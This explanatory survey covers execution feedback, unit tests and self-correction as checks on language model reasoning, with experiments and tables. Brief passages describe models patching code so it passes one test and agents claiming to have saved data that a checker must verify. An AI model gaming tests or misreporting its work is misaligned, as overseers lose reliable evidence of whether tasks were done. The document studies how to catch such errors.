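# Running code and operating real systems as a check on language model reasoning

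## What it means to check reasoning by running something

Execution feedback is the information returned by compiling a program, running it, or taking an action on a working computer system. It can be an error message, an output, a list of test results, a changed file or a measured running time. Researchers and software companies use it to check what language models write, because a model can fluently explain why a wrong answer is right. The practice started with short programming exercises and now extends to agents, systems in which a language model issues commands to a computer and uses the results to choose further commands.

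A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. Its initial training raises the probability of the token that came next in a very large body of writing. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that this objective puts statistical likelihood ahead of factual correctness, and traces hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, to it.

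Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with problems that take several steps. But the model produces both the steps and the answer by predicting tokens, and nothing else carries out the calculations that the steps describe. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model can break a problem into the right parts and still make arithmetic or logical mistakes while working through them.

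### A wrong answer with a good explanation

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The model answers `sorted(xs)[-2]` and explains that sorting arranges the numbers from smallest to largest and index -2 picks the second item from the end, so the expression returns the second-largest value.

The function correctly returns 4 for the list [4, 9, 2]. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3, because the sorted list is [3, 5, 5] and the second item from the end is also 5. For [7] Python stops with an error because there is no second item. The explanation describes sorting and indexing accurately. Its only mistake is leaving out the word "distinct", and a reader who checks it sentence by sentence can easily miss the omission.

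The request is the specification, the statement of what the program should do, but it does not cover lists with fewer than two distinct values. The crash on [7] therefore exposes a gap in the specification as well as a fault in the code, and somebody has to decide whether the function should return nothing or raise a clear error.

Compiling translates a program's text into a form that a machine can carry out, and a compiler rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. Running carries out the translated instructions on a particular input. Python does both in one go, compiling the file and then executing it. The executor is whatever carries out the program and returns the result, such as a Python interpreter, a compiler, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Code from a model may damage the machine that runs it, so developers confine the code to a sandbox. *Evaluating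 Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a sandbox built at OpenAI and designed to stop programs from altering the host machine, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out.

A unit test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the list example might call the function on [5, 5, 3] and check that it returns 3. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and released them as HumanEval, which became a standard benchmark. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a measure of text overlap, than programs that did the same thing as the reference. In the list example, if the reference is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`,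 where `set` removes repeats, the wrong answer differs from it by five characters, while a correct version with a loop shares almost no text with it.

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, whether it runs something or only reads. A false pass occurs when it accepts a wrong answer. For example, a verifier that tried only [4, 9, 2] would wrongly accept `sorted(xs)[-2]`. False passes are common enough to matter, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited coding tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A verifier can also reject a correct answer, which is a false fail, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) seems too generous in treating false passes as the only way such checks fail. For example, a test that expects the function to return nothing on [7] would reject a version that raises a clear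 error, although the request permits either.

Verifiers also supply scores for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Ordinary training requires a gradient, which describes how a slight change in each of the model's parameters would change the error. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) explains that compiler messages and test results don't provide one. Reinforcement learning can still use them because it computes how to make the model's own answer more probable, then scales that adjustment by the reward. If the reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the code passes its tests, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

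### What each kind of feedback reveals

Kinds of execution feedback differ in what they reveal and in what someone must supply beforehand. Compiling a program requires only the program. Running it also requires an input, and checking its output requires a correct answer. More advanced checks require well-chosen tests, knowledge of the system around the program, or a target figure.

Successful compilation shows that the text is a well-formed program. If the model had dropped the last bracket and written `sorted(xs)[-2`, Python would have rejected it before running anything. The complete expression compiles whether or not the list contains repeats. An empty file compiles too, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* when they trained a code model by rewarding it for output that compiled. They had to count blank outputs as failures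 and penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. When the model had to complete the last 25 tokens of a function, 94.48% of the results compiled, against 46.84% for the model they built on. Similarity to the original code rose only from 64.47 to 64.53. Text similarity is a poor measure of correctness, but these figures give no reason to think that the extra compiling programs did what they were meant to do. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) classes compilation as a syntactic signal, one about form rather than meaning.

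Running the code catches faults that compilation misses. If the model had misspelled `sorted`, Python would compile the function without complaint and stop when it reached the unknown name. A run on [7] also triggers the crash. But a run on [5, 5, 3] ends normally with the wrong number, and a developer who looked only for error messages would miss it. The choice of input also matters, because the program returns the right answer on [4, 9, 2].

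Comparing a program's output with a known correct value catches wrong answers, but only on the inputs that someone tried. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of problems in obscure programming languages, uses four labels for the possible outcomes. A "compile_error" means that the interpreter rejected the program before running it, a "runtime_error" that the program crashed partway, a "logic_error" that it ran and gave the wrong output, and "ok" that it passed the test. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` gets "ok" on [4, 9, 2], "logic_error" on [5, 5, 3], where it returns 5 instead of 3, and "runtime_error" on [7]. The code is the same each time, so a label describes a program's result on one input.

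This is why test suites collect many inputs. The original function fails a suite that includes both [4, 9, 2] and [5, 5, 3]. If the model then patches it to take the third item from the end whenever the list contains a repeat, the new version passes both tests but returns 5 on [5, 5, 5, 3], where the answer is again 3. Adding tests helps only if they differ in ways that could expose an error. The original function would pass a hundred tests on lists without a repeated number. It also matters who writes the tests, because a model that overlooked "distinct" when writing the function may overlook it again and give 5 as the expected answer for [5, 5, 3]. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write many unreliable tests of their own work.

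Some errors don't show up in the returned value. A version of the function that begins with `xs.sort()` can return the right number every time but also reorder the caller's list. If the list recorded bids in order of arrival, that order is lost. A check on the system's state, in this case comparing the list before and after the call, catches the change. Similarly, if an agent has to store the second-highest bid in a database, the checker queries the record instead of relying on the agent's message that it saved the figure. A state check misses changes in places nobody thought to inspect, such as a second record that the agent overwrote.

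Finally, a correct program can still be too slow to use. The expression `max(x for x in xs if x < max(xs))` finds the second-largest value in any list with at least two distinct numbers. But it searches the whole list for the maximum again at every item, so a list of 100,000 numbers takes about ten billion steps. Timing it on a long list reveals a problem that tests on three-item lists would miss. Correctness tests are still needed, because timing alone would favour a function that returns the first item of the list, which is fast but usually wrong. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that put code between a model and its tasks, describes a code-optimising system that measures running time, memory use and the number of arithmetic operations. The system stops when the program meets the user's time and memory limits.

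The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. A message such as "expected 3, got 5 on [5, 5, 3]" suggests that the repeated number is the problem, which a bare "fail" does not. *EsoLang-Bench* returns the input, the error label and up to 1,024 characters of error text for each of six tests. Among the systems that Fu and colleagues review, one for designing computer chips gives the most detailed feedback. It records signal values at every tick of the simulated clock and gives the model the values around the first mismatch.

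### Ratings, second opinions and look-ups

Human ratings record what people think of an answer after reading it. In the usual form of training on human feedback, as Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, people compare answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to score well on that reward model. A rater who doesn't think of repeated numbers may well prefer `sorted(xs)[-2]` and its tidy explanation to a clumsier function that works. But ratings can cover clarity, tone and usefulness, which unit tests don't measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement, since they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

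A second model's opinion is easier to get than a person's, and it can be mistaken for a test result. Fu and colleagues contrast two systems for writing code. In Self-Collaboration, a language model acts as the tester and writes a report. In AgentCoder, a plain Python script runs the program and reports what happened. Both reports may contain the words "test failed", but only the script's report is a record of running the program. Models can still help with testing, for instance by proposing inputs or explaining a long error log, and Fu and colleagues recommend that they interpret the results of runs without replacing them.

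*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists database look-up for factual questions as a source of verifiable reward, alongside unit tests for code, proof checking for formal logic, and wins and losses in games. A look-up verifies an answer by comparing it with something a person recorded earlier, without running anything. Running the list function on a new list, however, produces a value that may not exist in any record. A unit test combines both operations. It runs the program to get the 5, then compares it with the 3 written by the test's author, who could be mistaken.

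### From compiler messages to agents

HumanEval helped make running tests the normal way to measure code models. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none. The following year Wang and colleagues used compilation as a training reward. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) added unit tests, giving a program a higher score for compiling, a higher one still for running, and the highest for passing every test. Their method needed problems that came with tests, and *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) proposed a way to generate more of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval and found that pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

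Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to use execution for reasoning outside software. They had a model write a short program for a word problem, and an interpreter did the arithmetic. By 2025, developers were training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with verifiable rewards, for mathematics as well as code. Training has since moved on to whole working sessions. According to Fu and colleagues, OpenAI trained codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex on long, multi-turn coding interactions, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, continuously trains its Composer model on records of how people use the product.

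## Why a run can contradict a model when more text does not

A model that checks `sorted(xs)[-2]` by rereading it may conclude that it returns 3 for the list [5, 5, 3], but Python returns 5. The model's conclusion is a prediction from the same system that wrote the faulty code. Python computes the value by fixed rules that don't depend on the model or how it words its explanation, so the result can differ from the prediction however confident the model is. A difference shows an error in the program, the test or somebody's expectation.

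### Predicting a result and computing it

A model that overlooks the word "distinct" while writing a function may overlook it again while reading the function back. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of failure using incorrect programs that language models had written and that passed weak checks. They showed a model the program and an input, but not the original problem, and asked for the output. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, sometimes more often than they gave the program's actual output. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often. The models had no more trouble with their own programs than with those of other models, so asking a second model to review the code would probably not have helped much.

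Those models are old, and current ones predict far better. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, without tools or code execution. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters at each character, with a short input of 5 characters and a long one of 1,002. Across all the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning predicted 93.0% of final outputs on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. It scored 65.5% on the values of variables partway through a loop and 63.5% on their values just after the loop. Longer inputs also change which branches run and how large the numbers get, so length alone may not explain the drop.

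Real software is harder to reason about. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 questions about 12 large Python projects, such as which lines a test executes or what values a variable takes. The best of five models answered 37.71% correctly. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which lines of a program would run, then change the input so that a skipped branch ran instead. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of 13 models, did both correctly for 87.6% of the simplest programs and 55.3% of the most complex. All three groups of researchers got their correct answers by running the programs.

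The wording of comments also affects a model's prediction, but Python ignores comments. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted comments that contradicted the surrounding code. This lowered accuracy at predicting outputs by an average of 13.5 percentage points across 17 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Plausible but false hints about the result lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 32 points on one of the two problem sets. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and reasoning models such as o3-mini were mostly less affected. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on this year's models, which may be harder to mislead.

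A run can also supply facts that the program's text doesn't contain. In Python, `"".split()` returns an empty list, while `"".split(",")` returns a list containing one empty string. Python's library defines this behaviour, so a model that misremembers it can reason carefully and still predict the wrong output. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a chain of thought that fails because the model misjudges `split`, and Hasanov and colleagues found similar mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4.

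### What a contradiction shows

If the model predicts 3 and Python returns 5, the model has misunderstood the program, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer. But the mismatch alone doesn't show that the function is wrong, because that requires knowing from the specification that the answer should be 3. If the user had wanted repeats to count separately, 5 would be correct and only the prediction would be wrong.

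Sometimes the test is wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that, in a sample of invalid model-written tests, 28% checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran model-written tests on HumanEval's own solutions and found 151 errors, many due to wrong expectations in the tests. A failed test of this kind still shows that the code and the test can't both be right, but someone has to check the specification to find out which one to change.

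How much a passed check should raise confidence depends mainly on how often the check approves wrong answers. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right. A reviewer who rereads them approves 95% of the right ones but also 80% of the wrong ones, because the reviewer tends to misread the problem in the same way as the model. The probability that an approved answer is right is then

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) ≈ 73%.

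If a test approves 95% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones, the same calculation gives 92%. These rates are invented, but they show why a second opinion adds little when it repeats the original error.

### Prose, simulated code and executed code

When a model that writes and runs code does better than one that reasons in prose, there are two possible explanations. Writing a program may make the model set out its method more precisely, or Python may carry out the method more reliably. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, separated the two by comparing three conditions:

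- **Prose:** the model reasoned in words and could not use code.
- **Simulated code:** the model wrote a Python program, then worked through it in words to reach an answer.
- **Executed code:** a Python interpreter ran the same program, and its output became the answer.

The experiment used 1,113 problem instances from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, finding shortest paths and planning a travelling salesman's route. Six models attempted each instance under three random seeds, which gave 20,034 comparisons across the three conditions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral.

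Accuracy was 17.21% for prose, 17.37% for simulated code and 48.84% for executed code. The difference between prose and simulation could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 points). Execution scored 31.47 points higher than simulation (interval 29.20 to 33.71), and all six models gained. The program was the same in both conditions, so the gain must come from executing it rather than simulating it.

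Tong and colleagues split this gain into two parts. Let C be the event that running the program gives the right answer. Let e be the probability that the model's simulation is wrong when C holds, and r the probability that the simulation is right when C doesn't hold. Execution fails whenever C doesn't hold, so its error rate is

P(not C).

Simulation fails when the model makes a mistake in working through a good program, or when it doesn't make up for a bad one. Its error rate is

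P(C) × e + P(not C) × (1 − r).

Subtracting the error rate of execution from that of simulation leaves

P(C) × e − P(not C) × r.

Here P(C) × e is the share of cases in which execution succeeds and simulation fails, which was 33.08%. P(not C) × r is the share in which simulation succeeds and execution fails, which was 1.61%. The difference is 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points, the gap between the two accuracies. Subtraction gives the other two combinations:

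| | Execution right | Execution wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% | 17.37% |
| Simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% | 82.63% |
| Total | 48.84% | 51.16% | 100% |

The value of e is 33.08 divided by 48.84, or about 68%. So when a model had written a working program but tried to work through it itself, it got the wrong answer about two times in three. The value of r is only about 3%, and even that may overstate how often simulating a faulty program leads to the right answer, because the model may have ignored its program and answered from the problem directly.

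The gain varied widely by task. On the hardest optimisation problems, accuracy rose from 16.8% with simulation to 69.7% with execution. On ten of the 40 tasks, no model got any answer right in any condition. Some of those tasks involve sorting, which these models can program, so the required answer format or the scoring may explain the failures.

It is less certain that code is no better than prose until someone runs it. Tong and colleagues translated the programs into prose and gave it to models as worked reasoning. In the main comparison, this helped about as much as reasoning that models had written in prose from the start. But in a follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower with the translated reasoning, at every setting. Either the translation loses something or prose contains something useful that the code leaves out.

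The larger limitation is the choice of models, most of which are small or old. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger ones on a subset of 350 instances:

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 149 of 350 right (42.6%) | 174 of 330 right (52.7%) |
| Simulated code | 145 of 350 right (41.4%) | 116 of 158 right (73.4%) |
| Executed code | 175 of 324 right (54.0%) | 107 of 138 right (77.5%) |

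Execution scores highest for both models, but the percentages leave out different numbers of responses. If missing responses count as wrong, GPT-5.4 still improves from 41.4% with simulation to 50.0% with execution, but the order reverses for Claude Opus 4.6, which gets 49.7% with prose, 33.1% with simulation and 30.6% with execution. Counting every missing response as wrong may be too harsh, since some may only have had the wrong format. However, the Opus figures can't show whether execution helped, because more than half of the responses are missing from two of the three conditions.

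The benefit for the newest models is therefore uncertain, and probably smaller on short programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.0% on the shorter runs in Chen, Bucur and colleagues' benchmark, so an interpreter could add at most 7 points there, compared with 23 on the longer runs. Tong and colleagues' tasks have exact answers that a short program can compute, so their results are weak evidence about open-ended or loosely specified work.

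### Computing an answer and checking one

In the three-condition experiment, Python computed the answer. Nobody showed the model the output and asked it to reconsider, and no test compared the output with an expected value before it was accepted. Execution can also check an answer a model has already given, but evidence for one use doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 to multiply 127 by 82 and reply with only the number. It answered 10314, but the correct product is 10414. A user who ran the multiplication in Python would get the correct product and wouldn't need the model's answer. A user who already had 10314 could check it by dividing by 127. The division leaves a remainder, which shows that 10314 is wrong, but the remainder alone doesn't give the correct product.

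Checking a multiplication is no easier than computing it, but for other problems checking can be much easier. Confirming that a proposed timetable has no clashes takes one pass through it, while finding such a timetable may require a long search. When nobody knows how to compute something in full, a check can still cover part of it, such as whether a program behaves correctly on a few important inputs.

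Running a program doesn't show whether it solves the right problem. Tong and colleagues found that 70.43% of failures in the executed-code condition were wrong answers. The rest were syntax errors (9.34%), crashes (11.55%) and timeouts (8.67%). So in most failures, Python ran the program to the end and returned a normal-looking value, with no warning that it was wrong.

To show that execution works as a check, researchers need to measure how often wrong answers fail it and how often right answers pass. They also need to find out whether, after a failure, the model fixes the error, patches the code to satisfy one test, or breaks something that worked. Repairs should be compared with fresh attempts that take the same effort. When Gu and colleagues told models only that a program was wrong, repairs mostly succeeded less often than fresh attempts. They cite earlier work in which models beat their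 usual pass rate when told which test had failed.

### When the model writes both the program and the test

The model usually writes the program that Python runs, so only the step from program to output is independent of the model. Running the code removes mistakes in working through the program, which account for the 33.08% in Tong and colleagues' results, but it doesn't remove mistakes in understanding the task. If the model misreads the problem, Python will carry out the wrong method.

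A check also needs an expected result to compare with the run's output. If the model takes that result from its own faulty code, the run still shows accurately what the code does, but the check only compares the model's mistake with itself.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models' tests detect faults when the models write them after faulty code. They had five models write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks and kept solutions that ran normally but gave wrong outputs. They discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose the hardest remaining one for each task. The models' tests detected 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code, compared with 25% when written independently. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

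Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find. Even so, tests written by a model that never saw the faulty code missed three-quarters of these faults. Such a model can still misread the specification or fail to think of the input that exposes the fault.

Two other papers show that when models write tests from faulty code, the tests can confirm the fault. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote confirmed the bug, and 2.98% exposed it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. The test that a model wrote from the faulty version asserts that the texts don't match, while the test from the correct version asserts that they do.

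A check is therefore more informative when the expected result comes from the user's examples, an older version of the program that already works, or a rule that any correct answer must satisfy. For the list function, one such rule is that repeating an item must not change the answer. `sorted(xs)[-2]` breaks this rule because it returns 3 for [5, 3] and 5 for [5, 5, 3]. A program can detect the fault by comparing the two outputs, without being given the correct answer for either list.

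### Faulty and unpredictable environments

The same program can give different results under the same rules if it depends on the time, random numbers or a remote server. Python can also print a set of words in a different order each time the program starts. Chen, Bucur and colleagues excluded two programs from their benchmark whose outputs varied. People can also make mistakes when they set up a run, even if the interpreter works perfectly. The same researchers later found that they had stopped seven other programs at the wrong points, and they had to collect 69 predictions again.

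Repeating a run exposes random variation but not a fault that occurs every time, such as an outdated library. Running the program on a second, freshly installed machine may expose that kind of fault. Such faults are usually independent of the model's misunderstanding. An outdated library might crash a correct program, but it is unlikely to produce exactly the wrong value that the model predicted. Broken environments should therefore generally cause more false failures than false passes, unless the model can edit the environment or the tests.

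Sometimes there is no usable environment. Taherkhani and colleagues note that outside services or configuration files may be missing, that large projects can take a lot of resources to set up, and that untrusted code may be unsafe to run. Even when an environment works, the model has to use it and handle the result correctly. Sato points out that a model with a calculator may do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong, or make a mistake when it adds the calculator's result to its answer.

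### Thinking longer without new data

A model can find an error by reasoning more, without running anything. In Chen, Bucur and colleagues' tests, raising the reasoning setting from off or minimal to high increased overall accuracy by 33.1 to 55.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 25.2% to 74.8%. The models had no tools at either setting, so all of the improvement came from generating more text.

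Further text can correct a model's mistake about a deterministic program, because the program's output follows from its text, its input and the rules of the language. A reader who knew all of these and could carry out every step without a mistake would learn nothing from running the program. Running it gives a language model new information because the model has skipped steps or got some of them wrong. The next section covers experiments on self-correction, which test how often models find a correction by writing more text.

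Further reasoning runs into the same difficulties as the original answer, and the more steps a program has, the more chances a model has to make a mistake. Chen, Bucur and colleagues compared predictions for the same Python program on a shorter and a longer run. Across the four settings with high reasoning, 339 answers went from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one, and only 26 went from wrong to right. On 30 cases from a routine in NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the other six settings answered none. Running the code in Python produced the correct answers to all 120, though one routine isn't enough to judge library code in general.

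Training can make models better at simulating program execution. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training models to work through programs step by step, including programs the models had written. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether models can simulate a whole system. A model receives an action and the code that implements it, then predicts the system's reply and its new state. For actions that changed the state, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning predicted the reply correctly in 75.7% of cases but the new state in only 22.7%. An agent practising against such a simulation would often see the correct confirmation message while the simulated records were wrong.

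Some questions also depend on facts that aren't in the program's text. A model has to run a command to find out whether a particular file exists on the user's machine, which version of a library is installed there, or whether another process has changed a database record in the last minute.

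## Why convincing but wrong answers pass review

A developer who gets `sorted(xs)[-2]` from a model and doesn't want to test it can ask the model to look again, show the code to another model, or read it carefully. Any of these reviewers might notice that the function ignores the word "distinct", or might find nothing wrong with the explanation and approve the function. Researchers have measured how often each kind of reviewer approves wrong answers, and how often review makes an answer worse.

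### When the model checks its own answer

In self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information. Several early papers reported that this worked well, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of those results had depended on outside information. The earlier experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

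Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers deciding when to stop | Revised twice, with no outside information |
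|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A little algebra explains why the correct answers made such a difference. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, w the probability that a review turns a right answer wrong, and f the probability that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the review is

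a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × f.

Revising answers raises a model's accuracy only if (1 − a) × f is greater than a × w, where a is its accuracy before revision, f is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and w is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a is 0.955, so f has to be more than 21 times as large as w. If revision stops once the answer is correct, w is zero and accuracy can only stay the same or rise. In a multiple-choice test, telling the model that its answer was wrong also helps it by ruling out an option.

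When GPT-3.5 wasn't given the correct answers, it kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often sound relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and each time it scored 0.5 to 3 points lower than with its first answers. They used only 200 questions per test, so the smallest drop is a single answer and could be chance.

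Some reported gains from self-correction came from a fuller description of the task. On a task that required text to meet certain constraints, the model scored 53.0 at first and 61.1 after self-correction with the published instructions. But the request for feedback included information about the task that the original instructions left out. When Huang and colleagues added that information to the original instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

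### GPT-4 and an exact checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses puzzles that a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours a set of points so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words.

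GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 itself or a program that always judged correctly reviewed it. After a rejection, GPT-4 saw its earlier attempts and the criticism, then tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, GPT-4 received the original question up to 15 times with no feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

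| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews | Program reports only "right" or "wrong" | Fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback, so most of the improvement came from having many attempts and a reliable way to pick a correct one. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program also named the first mistaken move.

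GPT-4's failures as a reviewer were not all false passes. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, then went on to produce worse ones. In Game of 24 it approved 10.4% of wrong expressions and rejected 20.7% of right ones. Those rates may sound tolerable, but only about 5% of GPT-4's own first attempts were right. If the same rates applied to those attempts, the probability that an approved answer was right would be

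0.05 × 0.793 / (0.05 × 0.793 + 0.95 × 0.104) ≈ 29%.

About seven in ten approved answers would be wrong, because so many of the answers under review were wrong. For Blocksworld, where 40% of first attempts were right, the same calculation gives 75% of approved answers correct. This may be why GPT-4's reviews helped there and hurt elsewhere. If a reviewer's error rate is fixed, its approvals are least reliable on the problems the model most often gets wrong, which are also the ones where a user most needs a review.

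### Self-correction in newer models

Results for models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. A model can check a proposed solution by substituting the values into each part of the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. On review, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems.

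The gains were smaller on questions where a model can't check its answer as easily. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, losing more than a quarter of the answers it had got right. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, another hard reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but lost 38% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, but a user who sees only the revised answer can't tell which changes to trust.

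In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns after a review, and its score fell. The other four models improved, so this looks specific to that model and task. Still, it shows that a model can respond to a request for a review as if it had been asked to make a change.

Stav and colleagues compared one attempt with one attempt plus a review. They didn't test whether the model would have gained as much from several fresh attempts, so the review may account for only part of the gain. They also didn't include code-writing tasks, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would spot the fault in `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

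In *RefineBench* (2025), models trying to improve their responses over several turns could often fix faults they were told about but rarely found them by themselves. Without help, most models' scores stayed the same or fell by up to 2.5 percentage points, while commercial reasoning models gained up to 2.6. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. When told what to fix, most models improved substantially, and some that had started below 30% produced nearly perfect responses by the fifth turn.

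*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable to self-correction. It reports significant gains, particularly on tasks that need several steps or specialist knowledge, though corrections based on outside sources were more stable. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that even with several rounds of high-quality feedback, models stopped improving before they reached their best possible performance.

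Reasoning models already revise their work in the chain of thought before answering. Stav and colleagues suggest that this leaves less for a separate review to correct. Such revision would also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol predicted program results much better when it reasoned for longer, while other strong models gain little from rechecking a finished answer. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, accuracy falls as self-correction grows beyond a certain length. Harder questions may cause both the longer text and the lower accuracy, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra text makes answers less accurate.

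### When another model reviews the answer

A second model should help if its mistakes differ from those of the first. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. It adds that a model's own feedback can't supply a fact the model lacks. A different model might supply it. But different models often make the same mistakes, and the models Gu and colleagues tested had as much trouble with other models' faulty programs as with their own.

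Several copies of one model offer even less variety. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K problems and criticise one another's answers over two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. Accuracy was 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

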